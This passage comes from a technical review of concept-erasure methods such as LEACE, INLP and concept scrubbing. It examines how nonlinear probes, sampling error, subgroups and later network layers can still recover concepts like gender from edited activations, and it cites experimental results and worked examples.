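*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) found much more leakage with probes trained for longer. Pont and Garth used four datasets and reduced every activation to 128 dimensions. The concepts were whether a bird photograph has a land or water background, the gender of surgeons and nurses in Bias in Bios, the dialect of a tweet, and whether an online comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. They selected edits that kept linear leakage low, then trained a neural network probe with one to three hidden layers on the edited activations.

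The table converts their scores to balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on the two classes, so chance is always 50%. After each edit, a linear probe's balanced accuracy was below 55%.

| Concept | Before the edit | After LEACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background of photograph | 89.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| Gender of surgeon or nurse | 99.4% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Dialect of tweet | 78.0% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
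| Identity mentioned in comment | 71.4% | 68.0% | 65.7% |

For these probes, LEACE removed almost nothing. To predict gender, the network must have used remaining information that distinguishes men from women in the same profession. Most of the surgeons are men and most of the nurses are women, but guessing gender from profession would give a balanced accuracy of about 88% on these biographies, well below the network's 99%.

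Both studies erased gender from Bias in Bios, but the nonlinear probes reached 99% in Pont and Garth's study and 74% in *MANCE*. Pont and Garth trained on 21,145 biographies for up to 200 passes through the data, or more than 16,000 steps, and used validation data to choose the network's size and learning rate. The probe in *MANCE* had only 7,200 examples and 200 training steps, though its first layer alone had about 688,000 weights for the largest model. The studies also used different language models and professions, so the probes may not explain the whole gap. The limited training in *MANCE* is still a good reason to treat the 18.6 points as a low estimate.

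Akbari and colleagues compared earlier erasure methods, including INLP and several nonlinear ones, on BERT's activations. Even the best of them left about 12 points of leakage for the dialect of tweets in one dataset, 9 in another, and 8 for gender in Bias in Bios. INLP therefore left at least that much in each case.

### What does a failed probe show?

A successful probe proves that information remains. If a probe fails, the information may be gone, the probe may be unable to represent the right rule, it may have had too few examples, or its training may have stopped too early.

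One result in *MANCE* must be a failure of the probe. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy on gender after LEACE was 53.9%, exactly the chance level. After *MANCE* also deleted the covariance directions, a new probe reached 60.6%. The increase is too large to be sampling error, which is about one point on 2,400 test examples. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed some.

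A probe that has learned nothing and always gives the most common label scores exactly at chance, so an exact match with chance may reflect a failed probe rather than a successful edit. All five combinations in which LEACE appeared to succeed match chance to a tenth of a point, as do the 12 successes on sycophancy after the covariance step. The edits may well have worked in many of these cases, particularly because INLP also brought sycophancy close to chance in several models, but one briefly trained probe isn't enough to establish that.

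Akbari and colleagues make a failure more informative by training ten probes for every edit and reporting the highest accuracy. Three are neural networks with two hidden layers and different random starting weights, and seven are RBF-kernel support vector machines with different settings. This protocol would have caught the failure on the GloVe vectors as well as the one in their own experiment. Taking the highest of ten scores slightly overstates leakage when every probe is at chance, but with tens of thousands of test examples the effect is well below one percentage point.

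Researchers also look at the probe's accuracy on its training examples. If a flexible probe fits those examples but fails on new ones, it may have memorised them, or it may have needed more data to find the rule. If it can't fit even the training examples, the classes probably overlap closely. This check needs a moderately flexible probe, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a sufficiently flexible one can fit almost any finite set of labels, even when the activations carry no information about them.

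### How large should the probe be?

*Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) reviews the debate over how flexible a probe should be. Some researchers favour simple probes because, with enough training data, a very flexible one could learn a task whatever the activations contain. Others argue that simple probes can't handle tasks complex enough to be informative. Proposed compromises include comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels, and measuring how easily a probe extracts the information instead of whether it can.

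Strong probes are easier to justify when the claim is that a concept has been hidden. Someone who wants to recover the concept can choose any classifier, so a defence that works only against simple ones offers limited protection. A flexible probe might succeed by learning which label goes with which word, which would be poor evidence that the network uses the concept. It would still be a privacy leak, because an attacker could do the same.

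A larger probe is not always stronger. Akbari and colleagues also tried random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and a network with five hidden layers. Neither recovered more than their standard set of ten probes. Using varied probes and training them carefully may therefore matter more than adding layers.

### Tests that do not train a classifier

To avoid these problems, Levy and colleagues propose *indicator tasks*, which test for a concept without training a classifier. They used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for words that are not explicitly gendered, such as "engineer" and "lipstick". A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but two indicators hardly changed.

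The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether male-biased and female-biased words differ in how closely they relate to words about careers and families. Its score fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, and anything above 0.8 counts as high. The correlation between a word's original bias and that of its nearest neighbours fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

They conclude that the activations still encode gender in ways a linear probe cannot detect. This may be right, but the indicators are weaker evidence than they seem. The WEAT score divides a difference in average similarity by the standard deviation of those similarities. An edit that shrinks both by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so the score can be high even when the remaining difference is small.

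The neighbour test has a different problem. BERT computes a separate activation each time a word occurs, so the nearest neighbours of "engineer" may mostly be other occurrences of "engineer". The correlation would then mainly show that the activations still identify the word, which is enough to look up its original bias but does not show how the activations encode gender in general.

Indicators can also miss information that a probe detects, so, like probes, they can show that information is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Ravfogel and colleagues ran three versions of WEAT on the GloVe vectors after INLP, comparing men's and women's names with words about careers, mathematics and science. None of the three associations was statistically significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761), but the neural network still recovered gender from those vectors with 85% accuracy.

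Another approach compares the class distributions directly. Akbari and colleagues use the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between many functions of the activation and functions of the label. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, the covariance between x and the label is zero, but the covariance between x² and the label is 2. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the activation and the label are independent.

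This guarantee applies to the true distribution, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. The estimate also depends on the kernel's width, so an unsuitable width can make a real difference hard to detect, just as it can for a support vector machine. Akbari and colleagues therefore still use their ten probes to measure how much of the concept remains after an edit.

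## Does the erasure hold on new data and within subgroups?

A projection equalises the class means only in the sample used to compute it. On new examples the means usually differ slightly, because the projection removes only an estimate of their difference. Within a subgroup they can differ much more, since a concept can be hidden across a whole dataset and still be easy to predict within one part of it.

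### Sampling error leaves a mean difference

After LEACE or mean projection, a linear probe that minimises log loss on the fitting sample gives every example the same score. As He and colleagues point out, its AUROC on that sample is exactly 0.5 by construction, so it is no evidence about whether the erasure holds on new examples.

They also estimate how much of the difference remains on new data. In whitened coordinates, where each coordinate has a variance of about one within each class, let δ be the true difference between the class means. An estimate from n examples is δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. If a share p of the examples has the label, each coordinate of ξ has variance 1/(np(1 − p)). The projection P sends δ̂ to zero, so the difference that remains is

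Pδ = P(δ̂ − ξ) = −Pξ.

If δ is large compared with ξ, the squared length of this remainder in d dimensions is about

(d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

The remainder does not depend on how strongly the activations encoded the concept. It grows with the number of dimensions, and halving its length takes four times as many examples. For activations with 768 dimensions and two equally common Gaussian classes, fitting the projection to 10,000 examples leaves a difference of 0.55 standard deviations, so the best linear classifier could reach 61% accuracy. That accuracy falls to 53% with 100,000 examples and 51% with a million. If only 5% of examples have the label, the same precision takes about five times as much data.

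These figures are upper limits on an attacker's performance, because the attacker also has to estimate the remaining direction from limited data. He and colleagues fitted LEACE to about 93,000 face photographs at a time. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.55 for an attribute that half the faces have and 0.62 for one that 5% have. On new faces, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model.

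More data does not help if the new examples come from a different distribution. Ravfogel and colleagues list this as a limitation of INLP, which assumes a large training sample from the same distribution as the test data. Nonlinear methods also have a gap between theory and practice. Simai and colleagues state their guarantee for the whole population, but training uses finite samples and may not reach the conditions the guarantee requires.

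### Fitting the projection to the whole dataset

Researchers who want to publish an edited dataset could avoid this remainder by fitting the projection to every example in it, which makes the class means exactly equal in the published data. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) shows that this creates a different problem, because each edited example then depends on the labels of all the others.

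After mean projection, a classifier can compute the two class means from all but one example in the edited dataset and assign the remaining example to the nearer mean. Johansson proves that this classifier is always wrong, except for a tie when the remaining example lies exactly at its class mean.

For instance, suppose the edited examples of class A are at 1, 2 and −3, so their mean is 0, and the mean of class B is also 0. Leaving out the example at 2 moves the mean of class A to −1, so that example is now closer to the mean of class B. In general, leaving out an example moves the mean of its class away from it and doesn't change the other class's mean. If the activations were independent of the label, the classifier would have about chance accuracy.

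The edit has this effect because it removes accidental correlations along with real ones. In any finite sample, even random labels correlate slightly with the activations. Once the covariance over the whole dataset is zero, any pattern in one part of the data must be offset by the opposite pattern in the rest. A classifier that learns the pattern in one part then makes systematic errors on the rest.

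Johansson tested INLP on documents with positive or negative labels, using either weighted word counts or BERT's activations. The test used 32-fold cross-validation, in which a classifier trains on 31 parts of the data and predicts the labels in the remaining one. With word counts, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, far below the 50% expected by chance. The same pattern appeared with BERT's activations but took more rounds of INLP, especially in larger datasets.

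Cross-validation can produce scores below chance even without a projection. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports AUROCs consistently below 0.5 for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on random data. Leaving out a positive example makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, so the model tends to give that example a lower score. This effect cannot explain Johansson's theorem, because a nearest-mean classifier does not take into account how common each label is. Johansson also trained a model on random labels without a projection, and its predicted probabilities had a clearly different distribution from those after INLP.

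Brain-imaging researchers had already found a similar problem when removing confounds from their data. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from brain scans after removing the linear effect of brain size. When they removed it from the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy in some tests fell significantly below chance. This bias disappeared when they estimated the effect from only the training scans in each round of cross-validation. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this procedure gave a better estimate of performance on new scans, though results were mixed when the new data came from a different distribution.

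### When can someone reconstruct the labels?

The dependence between examples also appears in the distances between them. The four activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are all 1.41 apart. If the first two have label A and the others have label B, the distances contain no information about the labels.

Mean projection deletes the direction (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. The first activation becomes (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the third becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25). Activations with the same label are still 1.41 apart, but those with different labels are now 1 apart. The projection shortens the distance between two points only if they differ along the deleted direction, and here only points with different labels do. Anyone who sees the edited activations can recover the two groups by pairing the points that are farthest apart.

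Johansson recovered labels in this way from larger datasets, using *anti-clustering*, which divides points into groups whose members are as dissimilar as possible. After INLP, the groups often matched the original labels perfectly, particularly when there were many more dimensions than examples. This also worked on random vectors with 1,024 coordinates and labels unrelated to them, so INLP had added information about the labels that the original vectors did not contain.

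Johansson doesn't explain why dimension matters, but a short argument does for mean projection. Among splits into two equal groups, the total squared distance within the groups is largest when the groups have the same mean. The projection gives the originally labeled groups the same mean. Usually no other equal split has this property when there are many more dimensions than examples, so the search has a single best answer. With many more examples than dimensions, a vast number of splits have almost equal means, and nothing distinguishes the original from the rest.

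Anti-clustering recovers only the grouping, so an attacker needs at least one known example to tell which group has which label. Even so, Johansson warns against using these projections to protect privacy, and notes that their inventors never claimed they could. Summary statistics can also be misleading, since one measure of the distance between the positive and negative groups kept falling with each round of INLP while the individual labels became easier to recover.

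Researchers can keep a dataset's geometry from depending on its labels by fitting the projection to some examples and publishing only the rest. Sampling error then leaves a small mean difference in the published examples, so researchers have to accept one problem or the other. Both problems become small when there are many more examples than dimensions.

### Hidden overall but predictable among nurses

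Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be hidden across a set of biographies but still be predictable among nurses alone. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with all four groups the same size. The coordinate's mean is zero for both genders, so LEACE and mean projection leave it unchanged. But its sign still identifies every person's gender within each profession.

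This is why they trained each round of INLP on a single profession. In this example, a round on nurses alone would find the coordinate and delete it from every activation. Over many rounds, the method removes directions that predict gender within each profession, but some may remain. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compute a separate mean difference for each profession. Deleting these differences equalises the gender means within every profession on the fitting data and removes at most 28 directions.

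Without such a step, a lot of information can remain. Pont and Garth also took the edited activations that ordinary linear probes could barely classify and trained a separate linear probe on them for each value of a second label, such as profession. The table again gives balanced accuracy.

| Concept | Second label | Before the edit | After LEACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background of photograph | Type of bird | 92.9% | 86.2% | 80.3% |
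| Gender | Surgeon or nurse | 99.3% | 97.5% | 88.8% |
| Dialect of tweet | Whether it mentions a user | 80.9% | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Identity mentioned in comment | Whether it is toxic | 75.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

Each score pools both values of the second label. Predicting gender from profession alone would score about 88%. The score after LEACE (97.5%) is well above that, but the score after INLP (88.8%) is not. In the other three test sets, predicting the concept from the second label alone would score 50%, because both values of the concept are equally common within each value of the second label.

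### Useful activations must leak within a class

He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Let W be a label that the activations should still predict, such as profession, and Z the concept to hide, such as gender. Suppose each has two values, all four combinations occur, and the two are associated. If the edited activations are independent of Z but still contain any information about W, they must also contain information about Z among examples with the same W.

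To see why, suppose that 80% of the men are surgeons and 20% are nurses, that these shares are reversed for the women, and that the activations reveal nothing about gender within either profession. The distribution of activations for men is then 80% the surgeons' distribution and 20% the nurses', while for women it is the reverse. The distributions for men and women are equal only if surgeons and nurses have the same distribution, in which case the activations contain no information about profession.

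The same conflict affects linear scores when an edit only equalises the means. Suppose a score for "surgeon" averages 0 for female nurses and 1 for female surgeons, and separates the professions equally well among men. Linear guardedness then fixes the scores for men:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average over all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Men | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The averages for men and women match only because men score 0.6 lower than women within each profession. Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore use the score to infer their gender. The gap also makes male surgeons harder to tell from female nurses, since their scores now differ by 0.4 instead of 1. SPLINCE cannot avoid such a gap, because it equalises the overall means while preserving the activations' covariance with the task.

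The proposition does not determine how much a nonlinear attacker can recover. It also applies only when the labels are associated, although the earlier example with nurses at 1 and −1 shows that leakage within a class can occur even when they are not.

### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the means of the concept's groups within each task class and lets the overall means differ. It replaces LEACE's overall covariance between the activations and the concept with the covariances within the two task classes, c₀ and c₁. This gives a single idempotent map that deletes at most two directions. Fitting the map requires concept and task labels for every example, but it can then be applied without labels.

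In the example above, this target allows a score that averages 0 for nurses and 1 for surgeons, among both men and women. Men then average 0.8 overall and women 0.2, so the score still predicts gender through profession. This suits a hospital that wants to share a diagnosis and reveal nothing further, but not a recruiter who wants men and women to receive the same average score overall.

He and colleagues tested both targets on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with a collapsed lung as the task and a chest tube as the concept. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

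They fitted the erasers to one group of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The attackers were a linear classifier and a neural network. The first two rows of the table use whichever did better on validation data. The second and third rows compare only patients with the same diagnosis.

| AUROC for predicting | Unedited | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
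| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker scored 0.804 across all patients, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so the activations would have passed a check over all patients. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still scored 0.771. LEACE and TC-LEACE leaked about equally by this measure, but TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's accuracy by only about a quarter as much. Neither gave much protection against the neural network.

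After LEACE, the linear probe's errors follow the pattern in the surgeon example. Its AUROC for distinguishing collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube was 0.808 for untreated cases but only 0.614 for treated ones. Before LEACE, treated cases were easier to detect.

Subtracting the overall mean difference from each patient with a tube made the leakage worse, raising the neural network's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Most of the overall difference reflects the diagnosis, so subtracting it shifts patients with a tube away from others with the same diagnosis. For a single attribute with two labels, this subtraction is the same kind of edit as Oracle LEACE, which uses each example's true label.

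He and colleagues also fitted the erasers to data that included the test patients, to separate unavoidable leakage from sampling error. After LEACE, the linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance. Most of the linear leakage on new patients after TC-LEACE therefore came from sampling error.

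The evidence from faces is weaker. He et al. tested 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models, and after LEACE, attackers still averaged an AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 within task classes. In the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE reduced the loss from comparisons between faces that differ in the hidden attribute by about two thirds. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Where the association was weakest, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one.

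Erasing within classes also requires enough examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. On new patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE.

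## Can later parts of the network recover what a linear probe cannot?

Later layers can recover a concept that a linear probe cannot. Linear guardedness only limits predictors that use weighted sums of the activation, while later layers are nonlinear and can combine the activations of several words. They can therefore convert information that a linear probe cannot use into a form it can use, though they can't create information about a concept that is missing from everything they receive. In one model, LEACE removed a concept from the output of the first block, but after the next attention step, linear probes could predict it almost as well as before.

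### What later layers cannot do

Let X′ be the edited activation, Z the concept and f the rest of the network. If the rest of the network receives nothing except X′, the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(f(X′); Z) ≤ I(X′; Z).

The output f(X′) cannot have more mutual information with the concept than the edited activation X′ has, because any predictor g that works on the output gives a predictor g(f(·)) that works equally well on X′. If X′ is statistically independent of the concept, so is everything computed from X′.

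The argument fails for V-information because g(f(·)) may not belong to the family V. A linear probe on a nonlinear layer's output is not a linear function of the layer's input. In the square with matching labels on opposite corners, two ReLU units can compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for label A and 0 for label B. A linear probe extracts no information before this layer and one bit after it, although the mutual information is one bit in both places.

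Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating "usable information", as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about text. Embeddings of a text are easier to learn from than counts of its short word sequences, although the embeddings contain no new information.

Belrose and colleagues therefore limit the claim that a network can't use a guarded concept to cases where the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear probes are not expressive enough when nonlinear layers follow the edit.

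### When only a binary classifier follows

The condition is easiest to meet when only one linear classifier follows the edit. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether that classifier's decisions can reveal the concept. For example, the classifier might sort biographies into surgeons and nurses after an edit that hides gender from linear probes.

"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves that, when the concept and the classifier's decision each have two possible values, if the V-information from the edited activation to the concept is below ε, the V-information from the decision to the concept is also below ε. The theorem restricts V to classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a flat boundary the activation lies. It also assumes that no activation lies exactly on the classifier's boundary.

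The proof shows that combining two such classifiers always gives another classifier in the family V. Suppose a second classifier predicts gender from the first one's decision. If it gives the same answer for both decisions, its output does not depend on the activation. If it gives different answers, its output changes exactly at the first classifier's boundary. In both cases the combination is in V, so by assumption it cannot extract ε or more.

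LEACE does not generally satisfy the theorem's premise, because its guarantee covers convex losses and the loss of a classifier with only two possible outputs is not convex. In the square, the rule that accepts everyone with x₁ + x₂ above 1 accepts half of those with label A and none with label B. Its decisions carry 0.31 bits of information about the one-bit label, even though the square is linearly guarded.

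A second result, proved by Ravfogel and colleagues, uses accuracy instead. Suppose the two labels are equally common and no linear classifier reaches an accuracy of 50% plus ε. Then any linear classifier with two outputs accepts the two groups at rates that differ by at most 2ε. (They state the limit as 4ε because they add the differences for acceptance and rejection.) If a classifier accepted men more often than women by a margin g, guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone else would be right with probability ½ + g/2, so g cannot exceed 2ε.

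For example, if linear probes are at most 52% accurate, the acceptance rates differ by at most 4 percentage points, no matter how unevenly men and women are spread across professions. In the square, the best linear classifier is 75% accurate, so the rates can differ by at most 50 points, and they differ by exactly 50 under the rule above.

### How a softmax classifier can recover the concept

With more than two output classes, the combination of two linear classifiers can have a boundary that isn't flat. A softmax classifier computes a linear score for each class, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. After LEACE, each score has the same average for every label of the concept, but converting the scores to probabilities or choosing the class with the highest score is nonlinear.

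Suppose a classifier on the square has four classes with weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the corner (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the first class has a probability of 78% when α = 1 and 99.5% when α = 3. The classifier assigns each corner its own class. A second linear classifier, whose only input is the chosen class, can give opposite corners the same label and recover the concept completely.

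Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions containing only one label each. They give every region its own class. Each class's weights are the sum of the vectors perpendicular to the boundaries, with a plus or minus sign on each vector depending on which side of that boundary the region lies on.

For an activation x in region j, the score of class j exceeds that of any other class m by

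2α Σ |θₖ·x|,

where the sum covers the boundaries θₖ that separate the two regions. This is always positive, so the probability of the correct region approaches 1 as α grows. The predicted class then reveals almost one full bit about a concept with two equally common labels. Enough boundaries can divide any finite set of distinct points in this way, so in practice it matters how few classes are enough and whether they also work on new examples.

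The construction shows that a linear output layer can recover a concept hidden from linear probes, which earlier work, including the first papers on INLP and amnesic probing, assumed was impossible. BERT's word-prediction layer is linear but ends in a softmax over a whole vocabulary, so its predictions can still depend on the concept. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it does not contradict LEACE's guarantee, because the guarantee covers only linear predictors and two stacked softmax classifiers are not a linear predictor.

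### Recovering gender from biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how many classes are needed on real activations. They ran the Bias in Bios texts through BERT, reduced the activations to 256 dimensions and used RLACE to hide gender. Linear classifiers trained afterwards predicted gender with accuracy less than two percentage points above chance.

Next they trained two softmax classifiers as a single network. The first assigned each edited activation to one of K classes, and the second predicted gender from the result. On held-out biographies, they passed only the most likely class to the second classifier. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

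These classifiers were built adversarially and trained only to predict gender, so the K classes do not correspond to professions. Together, the two classifiers form a small neural network with a softmax hidden layer, so their success is another case of leakage to a nonlinear probe. The new finding is that a single choice among four to eight options can carry nearly all the information about gender. A classifier trained for another purpose would not necessarily make such choices.

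Ravfogel and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary training for classifiers with two outputs. They trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish each of 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse or psychologist and surgeon. These classifiers' decisions revealed much less about gender than the adversarial classifiers' decisions, which revealed less than a linear probe could extract from the unedited activations.

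The adversarial leakage with two outputs was not zero, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to RLACE's imperfect performance on new biographies. Another possible reason is that RLACE guards against ordinary log loss, which does not rule out informative yes-or-no decisions, as the square shows. In the experiment with more classes, they measured only adversarial leakage, so it is unclear how much an ordinary classifier of all 28 professions would reveal.

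### Refitting the profession classifier

The LEACE experiment on the same dataset offers some evidence about ordinary classifiers with many classes. LEACE cut the gap between men's and women's *true positive rates* (how often the classifier identified their profession correctly) from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158.

Refitting therefore undid about 65% of the improvement and raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The original classifier's weights relied partly on the difference between the gender means, and LEACE removed that difference without adjusting the weights to compensate. Refitting finds new weights that predict profession as well as possible from what remains, including features that still distinguish men from women within a profession.

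The refitting did not reward the classifier for predicting gender, so a disparity can return even when no one is trying to recover gender. The result does not show that the classifier recovered each person's gender. The limit on binary decisions would not prevent such a disparity, because it applies to acceptance rates across everyone, not among people who share a profession. Anyone retraining the output layer should measure the gap afterward, since a frozen classifier can make the edit look more effective than it will be in use.

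Before refitting, LEACE had also reduced the correlation between a profession's gap in classifier errors and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

### Why erasing at one layer may not last

When the edit comes earlier in the network, many nonlinear steps follow it, and they may also receive the concept from activations that weren't edited. A transformer computes a separate activation for each token, which is a word, part of a word or piece of an image. Its attention layers then update each activation with a weighted combination of information from other tokens. Editing one token's activation leaves the others intact, so later layers may be able to recover the deleted concept from them.

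Elazar and colleagues also studied BERT's activations for words they had replaced with a mask symbol, so the input at that position contained no information about the word. In the final layer, a linear probe still predicted the hidden word's coarse part of speech with 84.4% accuracy, only about eight points lower than when the word was visible. BERT must have computed the part of speech from the surrounding words, and it could do the same after an eraser removed part of speech from a single position in an early layer.

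Editing every position is not always enough either. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* tested this on AION-1, a 12-block transformer that represents each galaxy with 585 tokens, most of them pieces of an image. To remove information about each galaxy's spatial extent, the researchers fitted LEACE to the average of each galaxy's tokens after the first block, then applied the same edit to every token. As a control, they fitted another eraser to shuffled labels.

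The table shows how much variance linear probes on the averaged tokens could explain in new galaxies. The researchers used the model to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance.

| Property and stage | No edit | After LEACE | After shuffled-label control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent, right after the edit | 90.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Spatial extent, after the next attention step | 91.2% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
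| Spatial extent, at the end | 93.6% | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| Redshift, right after the edit | 82.0% | 71.5% | 81.9% |
| Redshift, at the end | 91.8% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

A single attention step restored nearly all the linear information about spatial extent. The later blocks receive only the edited tokens, so by the data processing inequality those tokens must still have contained the information.

The concept could survive in the differences between tokens, because the guarantee covers only their average. Suppose a galaxy has two tokens with values z and −z. Their average is zero for every z, but an attention step that weights them 0.9 and 0.1 outputs 0.8z. The researchers do not establish whether the later blocks rebuild the deleted representation or form a different one.

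At the end of the network, linear probes still explained 5.4 points less of the variance in redshift (before rounding) after the edit, compared with 1.1 points less after the control. The recovered information about spatial extent therefore did not fully replace what LEACE had removed. The loss may also include other information about redshift that lay in the deleted direction.

### Concept scrubbing

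Belrose and colleagues propose *concept scrubbing* to stop a concept from returning in linear form. The method fits a separate LEACE eraser at every layer, in order:

1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer for a labelled sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these activations and apply it to them.
3. Pass the edited activations through the layer to get the input to the next one.
4. Fit a new eraser to that input, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

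The order matters because each edit changes the activations in every later layer. An eraser fitted to the unedited network equalises that network's class means. If an edit in an earlier layer has moved those means, the same eraser may leave a difference between them.

Scrubbing requires much more computation than a single edit. Storing every activation in a layer before moving to the next took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the activations avoids that storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

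Belrose and colleagues used this method when they compared LEACE with SAL on seven language models. A separate program tagged the words. For each model, they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured prediction loss on another 4.2 million. The table adds the other six models to the figures for LLaMA 7B, again in bits per byte (lower is better). "Random" means deleting random subspaces of the same dimension, and the last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

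| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

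Random deletion had almost no effect except in the smallest model, while scrubbing part of speech with LEACE at least doubled the loss in every model. In the LLaMA family, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones before scrubbing but worse after it.

### Do these models use part of speech?

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The contrast with random deletion supports this, but the size of the increase doesn't measure that reliance, because some of LEACE's effect may come from damage to other information.

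A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use token frequencies, yet after scrubbing, three of the Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only those frequencies. Scrubbing probably produced activations that their later layers had never received in training, causing those layers to malfunction.

Random deletion is also a weak control, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually contain little of what the model uses. The directions that predict part of speech probably also help identify the word itself. A stricter control would delete directions of similar importance that are unrelated to part of speech.

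Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also add the correct labels back and check that performance recovers before concluding that a model uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues do not report this check for scrubbing, so their experiment can't separate the effects of losing part of speech from the effects of losing whatever else the edits removed.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025) included a different check for collateral damage in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or convert them into logical formulas. In one test, the models had seen phrases such as "on the table" attached only to direct objects and had to handle them on indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole translation model got 47.0% of these sentences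 right, but a subnetwork found by switching off some of its weights got 91.4% right.

Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced that smaller network's accuracy to almost zero. A linear classifier on the scrubbed activations still translated every content word correctly in 83.8% of sentences, compared with 87.9% before scrubbing. The damage was fairly specific to syntax, so this is stronger evidence that the network uses phrase boundaries than a comparison with random directions alone.

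Scrubbing only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects had a smaller effect. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the network partly relies on a method that does not use this syntax. The network may instead have recovered those boundaries from syntactic information that the edit left in place, or from a nonlinear encoding.

They argue that nonlinear encodings had a negligible effect, partly because a linear probe on the scrubbed encoder almost never labelled every word in a sentence correctly. But a linear probe's failure does not rule out a nonlinear encoding, and a probe can label most words correctly while rarely getting a whole sentence right. If a probe labelled 80% of words correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every word right in only 11% of ten-word sentences.

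Belrose and colleagues suggest that scrubbing a concept during training might produce networks that never rely on it, but they warn that networks could learn to get around the edits by encoding the concept nonlinearly. A follow-up by LEACE's lead author, *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), concludes that LEACE reliably makes features harder for networks to learn, which is a weaker effect than making them impossible to learn.

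## Can a concept be hidden from nonlinear probes, and at what cost?

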